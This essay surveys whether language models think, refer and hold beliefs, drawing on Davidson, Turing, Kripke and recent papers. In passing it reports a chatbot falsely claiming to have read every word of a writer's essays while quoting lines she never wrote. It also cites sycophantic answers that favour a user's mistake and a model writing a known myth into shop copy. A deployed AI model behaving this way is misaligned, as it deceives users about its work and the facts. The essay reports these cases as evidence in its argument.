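In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2023) consider a large set of possible translators from whale communication into English and choose the one whose output is most plausible according to a model of English text. They don't assume that the two languages have similar structures or subjects, because whales and people have much less in common than Spanish and English speakers do.

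A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose there are *N* possible translators, and each bad one has a probability α of turning any given whale utterance into obvious nonsense. If the utterances are independent, a bad translator produces no obvious nonsense from *m* of them with probability (1 − α)^*m*. The expected number of bad translators left is then at most *N*(1 − α)^*m*. Even if *N* is 10^30 and α is only 0.01, 10,000 utterances would almost certainly eliminate every bad translator. The number of utterances needed grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

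Goldwasser and colleagues prove more careful results for two simplified models of language and test them on artificial data. Errors become rarer as the language becomes more complex and as the two languages have more common ground. Complexity helps because a wrong translation of a long and varied conversation is likely to become implausible at some point, whereas if a species had only ten calls, almost any ten English messages might sound plausible.

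The method amounts to a principle of charity, since it assumes that whales mostly make sense by the standards of English text. Those standards reflect much that people have learned by observing the sea, diving and squid. But they could also mislead, because sperm whales find their prey by echo, and a correct translation of a remark about an echo's texture might sound like nonsense in English. A program that relied on plausibility would then penalize the correct translator.

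A wrong translator might never produce nonsense. Suppose one consistently confuses two species of squid, and whales say much the same things about both. Its translations would stay plausible however many clicks researchers recorded. To discover the mistake, somebody would have to find out which squid the whales were hunting.

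## What did Davidson require of a machine that converses?

Davidson thought that to find out what a computer is talking about, somebody has to see what it interacts with, much as they would have to see what a whale is hunting to find out which squid it is talking about. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator after five minutes of questioning.

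In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson says this prediction is probably right. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that machines have since succeeded at the game. According to Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was strikingly good at convincing people it was human. Davidson's objection doesn't depend on machines failing the test, so it applies to GPT-4.5 as much as to the machines Turing imagined.

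### Whose thoughts are behind the answers?

Turing hid the contestants so that looks and voices would not influence the interrogator. Davidson sympathises. If he found out that his best friend had hatched from an egg or was made of silicon, he would still believe that his friend could think. But normally we can tell that someone thinks just by seeing that he is a person, without knowing any of his thoughts, and hiding the contestants rules this out. The interrogator can find out *that* the machine thinks only by finding out *what* it thinks, and for that she has to know what it means by its words.

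Davidson then modifies Turing's test by dropping the human competitor, so the interrogator talks to a single machine and has to decide whether it is thinking. A machine might think and still be easy to tell from a person, and in a short contest tricks can fool even a shrewd judge. *Language, Thought and Turing* (Akoğlan, 2024) describes PC Therapist, a program that convinced five of ten judges in a 1991 competition that it was human. Its incoherent conversation came across as whimsical.

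If a machine writes grammatical English, gives answers that fit the questions, and seems to know a good deal about the world, Davidson grants that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible. The thought might belong to a person secretly typing the replies, but we can rule that out by truthfully telling the interrogator that the machine works on its own. It might instead belong to the programmer. Somebody who knew about dogs could have given the machine rules that connect the word "dog" with "bark" and "lead", but nothing that connects the word with dogs. The interrogator would then be right to read the sentences as meaningful English, but the machine itself would mean nothing by them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a more favourable view of machines, arguing that the intentions of a model's designers can give its outputs meaning and truth-value.

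Nobody writes such rules for a language model, which learns the connection between "dog" and "bark" from text during training. Davidson's question about whose thought lies behind the answers still applies, but the programmer is no longer the obvious candidate. The thought might instead belong to the many people who wrote the text.

### Bringing the machine into the open

An interrogator can usually learn what a speaker means in two ways. She can see that he is a person and assume that he learned his language in the usual way, or she can watch how his words relate to what happens around them both. Turing's test prevents both. Davidson objects that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", not that it shows her only the machine's outward behaviour. She can read the machine's sentences about dogs, but she can't see whether a dog makes a difference to what it writes.

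An interpreter couldn't learn what a machine meant by reading its program. In *Representation and Interpretation* (1990), Davidson points out that a program specifies which symbols follow which, not what they stand for. The designer may intend a symbol to represent dogs, but that doesn't mean it represents dogs for the machine. Even a builder who copied a real person molecule by molecule, and knew every physical fact about the copy, might have no idea what it was thinking.

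Davidson therefore changes the test again, so that the interrogator can watch the machine deal with objects that she can see too, and check how its answers depend on them. For this to work, the machine must respond to many of the features of the world that she notices, and she must be able to tell that it does. This means the machine's body matters. Turing had seen little point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, and Davidson replies that this is "more of a question than he thought". Davidson doesn't say how closely the machine must resemble a person, but he notes that blind people perceive the same things as sighted people, and that there are many ways to express an emotion. He thinks it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

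### Dogs and cogs

Suppose that, as far as the interrogator can tell, the machine now applies the word "dog" to dogs. If a person did this, she could assume that he had learned the word through encounters with dogs. But somebody may have fitted the machine this morning with a camera and a program that produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range.

Davidson explains why this matters with an argument he takes from Putnam. Like Otto with his model cows, the man in this argument has met only lookalikes. They are cogs, different creatures that look exactly like dogs. He calls them "dogs", so when he first meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong. He differs from us only in his past. A computer that has never experienced a dog, and has no memory of one, can't mean *dog* by "dog" either. Davidson adds that there is no reason to think it means anything at all.

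The man who grew up with cogs has a false belief about the animal in front of him, but it is still a belief. His case shows only that the past can affect *which* thought a speaker has. To conclude that a machine without the right past has *no* thoughts, Davidson also needs the premise, which Sosa disputed, that words can get their first meanings only from encounters with things.

*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) gives a more extreme version of the Twin Earth argument about text. It imagines two worlds whose inhabitants share no concepts but happen to use the same words, with the same probabilities of one word given another. A language model that has learned only those probabilities can't tell which world a word is about. The paper concludes that language models cannot understand what they produce. But the man's past settled whether he meant dogs or cogs, even though his present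 responses didn't. Likewise, the origin of a text may settle what a model's words are about even if the text's statistics leave it open.

### What a machine can do without

In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson asks what we could take away from a person and still have a thinker, and what we would have to add to a computer to get one. A thinker doesn't need a person's origin, since an artefact might think. Nor does it need a person's material, since it would make no difference if we were made of silicon or reconstituted orange juice, provided that the material worked in the same way. Size and shape matter only if they would keep a creature from making its beliefs and feelings known.

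History has to stay. A thought about "stars or squid or sawdust" must trace back causally to samples of them, and an artefact can think only if it is able to learn and has already learned from dealing with the world. (As before, he insists on such contact only in the most basic cases.)

Davidson thought computers lacked the many other thoughts that any one belief or desire requires. To play chess, a player has to want to win, or at least understand winning, and this takes some idea of rules and games and of doing things for their own sake. A player must also have other desires that compete with this one. Beliefs are similar. A computer of the time could inform a traveller that Alitalia Flight 19 left Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. According to Davidson, it didn't *know* this, because it didn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Each of these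 facts would be easy to add, but this belief, like the one about melting ice, depends on a great many others. Until a system has them, we can say it contains a representation of the timetable, but we can't interpret it as believing that the flight leaves at 8:30.

### Can a machine think without having met anything?

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that a robot assembled in a laboratory or by a freak sandstorm could not mean Plato by "Plato", because it would have no causal connection with him. But he thinks the robot would lack only certain concepts, not the ability to think. A brain in a vat that dreams of a pink elephant is thinking, and it can grasp that there is a four-legged creature moving about. If you discovered that you were such a brain, he argues, you would have to admit that your concept of Plato was empty, but not your concept of a leg, since you need only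 know what legs do to have that concept. The brain could also be as good at mathematics as you are.

He considers the reply that a brain without causal ties can't grasp any propositions at all. In that case, he says, intelligence must be something other than skill with propositions, because Einstein's brain in a vat would obviously not be stupid.

The leg is a weak example, because legs hold up and move a body, and Davidson would ask where the brain got its concept of a body. The dream also assumes that the brain has experiences, which a machine that converses may not have. (Kuczynski leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks.) Mathematics is a better example, because the number seven doesn't act on anybody, so nobody's concept of it can depend on having been affected by it. Davidson could answer that people learn numbers by counting things, which is true but doesn't show that a machine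 must start the same way. He denies that being good at finding proofs makes a machine a thinker, because such a machine can do little else. That reason would not count against a machine with a large and connected body of mathematical beliefs.

### Machines in the triangle

Several philosophers have applied triangulation, in which two creatures respond to an object and to each other's responses, to present-day machines. Quandt (2022), in *AI in society*, doubts that AI systems do this. In his view, they may respond to a person or to an object, but not to the object *in light of* the person's response. A robot vacuum steers round a chair leg and stops when its owner tells it to, but it doesn't take her frown at the carpet as a sign of dirt. Quandt says triangulation comes in degrees, which fits Davidson's remark about children. However, one of his measures is how readily people presume that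 the machine has intentions, and people readily presumed this of PC Therapist, though it was a very simple program.

Akoğlan applies Davidson's objection to GPT-type models, which learn from language alone and share no surroundings with us. On this reading, the difficulty is detecting whether they think, and a robot or a model that also takes in images might overcome it. Astapova-Vyazmina (2026) also requires a causal history in a shared world. Without one, she argues in *Davidson's Triangulation and Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system risks remaining a "semantic zombie", like Swampman. A new robot might therefore pass Akoğlan's test on its first day but fail hers. Davidson himself asked for both observation and a history.

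*The Post-Turing Condition* (2026) proposes "synthetic triangulation", in which machines compare their representations of the same object without continuous human involvement. This would hardly have satisfied Davidson, for whom the only test of thought was whether a human interpreter could understand it. In practice, two copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is responding to the object rather than to a quirk of the image.

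### The systems of 2026

Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that since early 2023 language models have become more capable and more multimodal, handling images or sound as well as text. Developers also more often build them into systems that use tools, such as web browsers and programs that run code, and can work through long tasks.

Current language models clearly meet Davidson's demand for breadth, at least in the information they have. A model can explain what a flight is, find Turin on a map and suggest what to do if the 8:30 is cancelled. It is less clear whether models have desires of the kind he describes. Davidson says that ordinary desires compete with other values, change with experience and "grow stale with repeated frustration". A system that abandons an approach after five failed attempts does something similar, but its goal came from a user's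 instruction, and it may keep no trace of the failures once the task is over.

Language models partly meet the demand for observation in the open. An interpreter can show a model a photograph of a dog, then one of an empty field, and see whether its answer changes, as Quine's linguist did with the rabbit. This doesn't settle whether the model is responding to dogs or to pictures of dogs. A system that uses tools is a better case. When asked to repair a program, it opens files, edits them, runs a test and reads the result, and the interpreter can open the same files. If the system reports that a failed test passed, she can point this out and see whether it withdraws the report and looks for the fault. If it does, it is responding to the file in light of her response, which is what Quandt found missing. For words like "file" and "error", such a system comes close to what Davidson asked for.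 It usually has no face and can't walk over to look at a dog, but Davidson cared about bodies mainly because they make communication possible.

The demand for a history is the hardest to judge. Developers train many models partly by having them attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, so a model may well have learned about files by dealing with files. But it has encountered dogs mostly through people's writing and photographs. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence in the training text as a sample that depends on what a society's members have collectively sensed and done. If this is right, dogs are among the causes of the model's use of "dog", and in a world of cogs, cogs would have been among the causes instead, even if every sentence in the training text had been the same.

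But Davidson wanted the artefact itself to have learned from interacting with the world. He says that you don't know a person you have never "seen or talked to or corresponded with", which implies that you can get to know someone through letters alone. Those letters are written by the person you get to know, though, and the text about dogs wasn't written by dogs.

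## Do a language model's words refer to things it has met only in text?

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. In their best-known illustration, as Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, two English-speaking castaways live on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it works out which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself, using the patterns it has learned.

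Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that the castaways never notice the switch. Even then, the octopus's replies may mean nothing. It sends the signals for "coconut" at the right moments, but perhaps only the castaways connect those signals with coconuts.

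### Luke and the ants

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) compares two instances of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the first, ants wandering through sand happen to leave a pattern that looks like the sentence. In the second, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts it to you. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article making this claim. He has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem, whereas the ants haven't said anything.

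Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference. The only substantial thing he believes about Peano is in fact true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. What he has is a name that he got from other people, who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Saul Kripke had made this idea famous in *Naming and Necessity*. Applied to language models, it gives the following argument:

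1. A word refers to something because of the history of its use in a community of speakers. The user needs no particular knowledge or experience of the thing.
2. A language model learns its words from texts in which they already have such a history.
3. So if the model counts as a member of the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that the arrangement of words in a text doesn't determine what the words refer to, but they point out that a model's training text also has an origin. A model trained on texts from Earth would therefore inherit a word for H2O, even if the texts on Twin Earth were identical.

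They claim to have shown only that models look much more like Luke than like the ants, not that models belong to our community of speakers. To make isolation from the world seem less of an obstacle to reference, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with anyone is through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano.

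Davidson would presumably have objected that Izzy has dealt only with text. The example makes Davidson's requirement look too strict, but it is less helpful for thinking about models, because Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and nobody doubts that he intends something by his messages.

### Why water and not oxygen?

Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, your use of it doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention could be very minimal, since small children use names successfully without being able to say anything about linguistic communities. They leave open whether a model can have even a minimal intention of this kind.

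Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that without such intentions the history of a word is not enough to determine what it refers to. He assumes that explaining a fact means explaining why it holds *rather than* some alternative, by pointing to a difference between the two. Suppose John has paresis, a condition that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and his friends do not. He has it and they don't because he had untreated syphilis and they didn't. History can explain in the same way why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because only H2O has played a part in our use of the word. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than *oxygen*, because oxygen was also present whenever people used the word in front of water.

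Ostertag argues that deferring to chemists can't make our word "water" refer only to pure H2O, because chemists don't reserve the word for that. A chemist who asks for a warm water bath wants something that is mostly H2O, while one studying the effect of isotopes may want something much more specific. To say which of these uses the rest of us defer to, we would have to appeal again to the beliefs and abilities that history was supposed to replace.

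Davidson found this difficulty in Burge's "normal cause", and it is a real one for anybody who wants history alone to explain how "water" got its reference. It seems less serious for language models, because people had already given the word its reference, somehow, before any model was trained. A photocopy of a chemistry textbook is about H2O, and the photocopier doesn't need to distinguish H2O from oxygen. A model needs a way to borrow a reference that others have fixed, so Kripke's condition is the one that matters. Ostertag agrees that nothing in principle prevents a model's words from referring if models can have the right intentions, or if borrowing doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is the case.

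### Which bat is in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, turn the doubt about intentions into an argument:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whatever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.
3. So what language models produce has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to be saying so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think what she said is still false, because she meant the animal. They then generalise from ambiguous words to all words. Any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible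 languages, so something has to connect a given use of it with one set of conventions. If Sita says, "There is something in the boot," she may be talking about a car or footwear, depending on whether she is speaking British or Canadian English.

The intentions they require are simple. Sita has a concept for each kind of bat, and it is enough that one of them leads her to speak. But they think a language model lacks even this. It breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The letters "bat" get the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. Training then adjusts the model to better predict the next token. Engineers can train the same kind of network on brain scans or protein structures, and nothing in the vectors marks them as standing for language.

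On this view, a chatbot's answers seem meaningful only because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot replies that a bat can, you assume "bat" means the animal, since the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this apparent meaning "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn a great deal from it.

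Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but reject the first premise, even for people. Suppose somebody tries to say "Cats belong to the family Felidae" but says "rats" instead of "cats" by a slip of the tongue. The speaker never intended to use the word "rats", yet the sentence is false rather than meaningless, and it would lose the speaker a point in a quiz. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then tests the patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

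Both speakers intended to say something in English, so their slips show only that words can have a meaning the speaker didn't intend on that occasion, not that words can have meaning without any intention to say something. For the stronger claim, Stone and Stojnić need their own account of what makes a sound or mark a particular word. In a human speaker, an unconscious process selects an item from a mental store of words, and sometimes it selects the wrong one. The speaker has used whichever word the process selected, and that word has its own history. "Racket" in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise began as an English imitation of the sound. This account also explains Sita's case without mentioning her intentions. Her sentence was about the animal because she had selected the word for the animal.

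Whether models select words in a similar way is partly a factual question, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description is incomplete. "Bat" does start with the same vector every time, but a modern language model then recalculates the vector using the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić explain how training separates the two meanings of "racket". The model predicts text better if the vector for "racket" helps to predict sports vocabulary when the word appears near "serve" and "fault", and words for sounds when it appears near "din" and "banging". They cite good evidence that trained models distinguish word senses like this. They compare such a model to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

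A vector that differs for the two kinds of bat and leads the model to produce the word looks rather like the slight intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye asked for. They could answer that Sita's concept is about bats, whereas the vector is only about which tokens go together. The dispute then depends on what a model's internal states are about.

### Uranium and the raters

Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, after Stevan Harnad's older symbol grounding problem. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. You look up one string of shapes and find only more shapes, so you never learn what any of them refers to. A model that relates vectors to other vectors seems to be in the same position.

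Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model a camera would not help its words refer to things. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network trained on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but these links would only connect one representation with another. The network would have had no more direct contact with footballs than a language model has.

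They propose two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state *because* it carries that information.

A language model can meet the first condition because the people who write its training text live in the world and write about it. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have. The second condition is harder to meet, since predicting the next word seems to require only information about text. However, developers then train chatbots to give accurate answers, and the accuracy of an answer about uranium depends on uranium. If a state in the model survives this training because it helps the model get such answers right, it has the function of carrying information about uranium, and the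 model misrepresents uranium when the state fails to carry it. Williams explained Sally's perceptions by similar functions, which Sally had inherited from her ancestors.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because this helps it predict the next move.

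Cojocariu maintains in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the problem remains unsolved. One reason for doubt is that uranium itself does not determine which of the model's states survive this training. People compare the model's answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the model to score well with that program. Stone and Stojnić mention findings that raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a user's mistake to one that disappoints the user. So the surviving states may have the function of tracking what raters approve of, and be about uranium only where the raters know the facts. Quine and Davidson's dispute over nerve endings and rabbits had the same form. Training on tasks with an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, does not need raters, but it ties the model to a much narrower part of the world.

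A reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post worried instead that simple industrial controllers would seem to have states about the world too, because engineers also tune them until their internal states guide them to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept this. They claim only that some of a model's states have content, and they deny that this implies a mind or any understanding of language.

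### Marion Starlight

A language model's words can inherit their reference from human text, but inheritance can't explain how a name that nobody has used before refers to something. Lederman and Mahowald raise this problem in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* while defending a view they call bibliotechnism, on which a language model passes on meaning as a library or a photocopier does and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare. New sentences can also inherit their meaning. A program that swaps names at random might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and therefore meaningful, even if nobody has written it before.

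This works because "Plato" already had a reference. But Stone and Stojnić report that Lederman and Mahowald also discuss a case in which GPT-4 had to give a real historical figure a new name and describe the person under it. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is apparently Robespierre, whom no earlier text had called Marion Starlight. If the name refers to him, the simplest explanation is that GPT-4 intended it to. A bibliotechnist can't accept that explanation, but an interpretivist might, because interpretivists hold that to have attitudes such as intentions is to be well explained by them.

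Stone and Stojnić think the name refers to Robespierre regardless of anyone's intentions. Suppose a friend plays the same game with Paul Barras in mind, but misremembers the history and gives the description that fits Robespierre. In their view, the friend's text is still about Robespierre. This is in effect Wilson's old rule for "Caesar", that a name refers to whoever makes most of the statements containing it true. Luke's text message shows that the rule fails for established names, since his statement is true of Gödel. The rule may work better for a new name, which has no earlier use to conflict with the description. But their claim about the friend is debatable. If you asked your friend who Marion Starlight was and heard "Barras", you might well conclude that your friend had described Barras badly.

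Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever would rather change the theory of reference than ask whether models satisfy one designed for humans. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), as Hattiangadi and Schoubye summarise it, they propose that a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of a body of information received in training. The system needs neither intentions nor deference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned under that name, the proposal implies that a chatbot telling a bank customer called Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. As with Marion Starlight, the name's reference depends on the current conversation, which a rule based only on training leaves out.

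In later work, Cappelen and Dever go further and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would have to be for ChatGPT to have one.

### Can the interpreter just use English?

Anders Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) distinguishes five standard positions. They differ over whether all language models have meaningful states and outputs or only chatbots trained on feedback, whether meaning consists only in links between words or also in reference to things, and whether reference comes from causes inside or outside the system. Mandelkern and Linzen think the words' history outside the model matters most and feedback makes no difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière think feedback matters a great deal because it changes what the internal states are for.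 Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even the meanings that depend only on links between words. A model may use "and" exactly as the rules of logic require, but nobody thinks that an electrical circuit following the same pattern means *and*.

These differences affect what an interpreter can assume. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, there is nothing for her to discover, and they say she should choose whichever reading she is likely to learn most from. If the model's words inherit their reference, she can look them up in a dictionary, which Quine's linguist could not do. Of Davidson's two unknowns, meaning and belief, she then has only belief left to work out.

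That is a great advantage, as a conversation from 2025 shows. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them warmly and, when she became suspicious, assured her that it was reading "every word". It also quoted lines she had never written. As Stone and Stojnić point out, we can call these statements false only because we take them in their ordinary meaning. We know what ChatGPT meant by "word" without having to observe it in front of various objects.

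But the dictionary gives the meaning of the sentence, while radical interpretation also aims to find out what the speaker means and believes. Stone and Stojnić set aside whether a chatbot that outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means that Madrid is the capital. Davidson didn't assume that even people always use words with their dictionary meanings. His example is a friend who calls a ketch a yawl.

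The same problem arises with models, particularly when they describe themselves. Suppose Guinzburg had pasted an essay into the conversation and the model had said, "I've read your essay." The statement is false if "read" has its usual meaning, which involves something like a human reader's experience, but true if the model uses the word for whatever it does with text in its input. The history of the word favours the first interpretation, since until recently only people read essays. To test the second, an interpreter could check whether the model says it has read the texts in its input and denies having read missing ones. The model failed that test in Guinzburg's actual conversation.

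So English gives the interpreter a good first guess about what each word means, and she will hardly need to check the guess for "Madrid". But English doesn't help her interpret the states inside the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that these states may group things quite differently from human concepts, because the model's training was so unlike a human life. For example, a state that tracks whatever raters tend to approve of might influence answers about uranium, essays and Peano, and English may have no word for what it represents.

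## Does a language model's behaviour warrant ascribing beliefs to it?

An interpreter who can take a model's English at face value still has to find out which sentences the model holds true. This was comparatively easy with Kurt. When she asked him "Es regnet?" he might have been joking, but he seldom said both yes and no within a minute, and the answer was clearly his. A language model may contradict itself that quickly, and it may be unclear whose answer she is getting.

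### Which answers count?

A language model generates an answer one token at a time. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it selects a fairly probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose you ask for a one-word answer to "Are whales fish?", and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" a probability of 0.1. If you ask in ten new conversations, you can expect about one "Yes".

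Suppose a model answers in nine conversations out of ten that whales are not fish, and in the tenth that they are. An interpreter who took every answer as a sign of belief would have to conclude that the model thought whales were fish in the tenth conversation. This seems wrong, since only a random draw distinguishes it from the other nine. Because Davidson's later method needs degrees of belief, she might instead use the whole spread of answers and conclude that the model is 90 per cent confident that whales are not fish. But 0.9 is the probability of a word, which can be very different from confidence in a claim. If you ask a model to name a prime number below ten, its answers may be spread evenly over 2, 3, 5 and 7, even though it would confirm every time that each is prime. If you ask whether a fair coin will land heads, it may always reply that nobody can know, and it would be absurd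 to conclude from this consistency that it is certain about the coin.

She could also count only the answers that stay the same when she rephrases the question, disputes the reply or asks what follows from it. This is closest to what Davidson meant by holding a sentence true, an attitude that is supposed to explain many different things a speaker says. However, some challenges should change the answer. Someone who believes that whales are fish should change their mind after reading a zoology textbook, but not after being asked "Are you sure?" five times. To judge whether a speaker has responded correctly to a challenge, the interpreter needs her own view of what counts as a good reason, so she is relying on charity again.

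Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, thinks that holding a sentence true takes more than answering consistently. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) he separates the bare model, which only predicts sequences of words, from the dialogue system built around it. He thinks it at least makes sense to say that the whole system has beliefs, but he denies that a simple question-answering system has any, because it can't use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways people do. His later *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) gives the example of a friend who is asked whether a pot is full of water and can go and look, which a text-only chatbot can't do. Shanahan adds that the need for caution lessens as systems acquire cameras and bodies. His objection is about what particular systems can do, and a coding agent that opens a file to check its own claim about the contents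 already answers part of that objection.

Role-play is a harder case. When an actor playing a flat-earther says on stage that the earth is flat, nobody treats this as evidence against her believing it is round, because we can talk to her after the show. When a model stops playing a character, the helpful assistant that answers may be another role. Shanahan suggests that a model may play a distribution of characters at once instead of one fixed character. The interpreter therefore needs some idea of whose sincerity she is judging before she can decide which answers are sincere.

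### Who is speaking?

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new AI entity has gradually emerged from their conversations with a chatbot. They often give it a name, such as "Aura". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's description of these emails and goes through the candidates he considers for what such people are talking to:

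- *The model*, meaning the trained weights. These are only numbers, and they do nothing until a computer runs them.
- *A hardware instance*, meaning a particular machine that runs the model. Such a machine serves many users at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another.
- *A virtual instance*, meaning a running copy of the model that several machines may implement over time. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation without seeming to destroy the speaker.
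- *A thread*, meaning a series of processing steps, each of which receives the record of the conversation so far from the one before.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes the thread to be what we talk to. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his reply to the worry that something so scattered can't be real. He compares the thread to an online shopping cart, which also runs on several machines around the world but is a real virtual object that reliably keeps your things until you pay.

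The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks it is an illusion that a single speaker lasts through a conversation with a language model. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his reasons. Computers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may handle successive steps of one conversation, and only a written record carries over from each step to the next. Birch compares this with a doctor taking over another doctor's clinical notes, which doesn't make the second doctor a continuation of the first. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model have the same dispositions, which two doctors do not. If the second doctor were an exact functional duplicate of the first, with the same memories, we would probably count them as psychologically continuous.

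Keeling and Street recognise that that reply doesn't cover services that send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. They therefore take the speaker to be a character that emerges in the conversation as the user and the model each try to predict the other. Their standard for what is real comes from Daniel Dennett, for whom a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail. By this standard, Aura's beliefs are real if you can predict a conversation efficiently by ascribing beliefs to Aura but not by tracing the computations.

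But this should not give every character a mind. Keeling and Street discuss a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Ascribing a hatred of bards to the Queen helps to predict the game, but they deny that she has a mind, because two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, explain the game more simply and robustly than four. Whether there is a stronger case for Aura having a mind than for the Queen therefore depends on whether something with a mind plays Aura, as Roberta plays the Queen. If the model has goals of its own and plays Aura to achieve them, the simpler explanation needs only the model's mind. Keeling and Street reject that explanation, but they claim only that their own is plausible, and they leave open whether Dennett's view of the mind is correct.

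The choice of speaker greatly affects how charitable the interpreter has to be. If the weights are the speaker, everything the model writes to millions of people comes from one speaker, and that speaker constantly contradicts itself. If each thread is a speaker, most of these contradictions become disagreements between speakers. Congdon would divide speakers even more finely. He expects that if two different models took turns producing the tokens of a single reply, the reply would still be coherent, and he concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens.

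An interpreter who divided speakers this finely could remove any inconsistency by positing a new speaker. Nobody would accept this for Kurt, who can change his mind. Dennett's standard discourages it somewhat, because each additional speaker makes the description longer. The standard may also favour dividing speakers differently for different beliefs. Ascribing the belief that Paris is in France separately to a million threads would lengthen the description needlessly, but an interpreter who wants to predict what Aura will say about Aura's future has to consult that particular conversation.

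Birch's objection is about how companies run models, and even if it succeeds, it doesn't rule out beliefs. He accepts that a model could in principle have momentary mental states, and denies only that these states form a lasting mind.

### What does the model believe about goldfish?

Suppose a user asks a model whether goldfish forget everything after three seconds. The model says that this is a myth and that goldfish can remember things for months. In a separate conversation, a woman says that she sells fishbowls and that when customers worry about the fish getting bored, she tells them about the three-second memory. She asks the model to write a notice for her shop. The model writes, "Goldfish forget everything after three seconds, so every lap of the bowl is an adventure."

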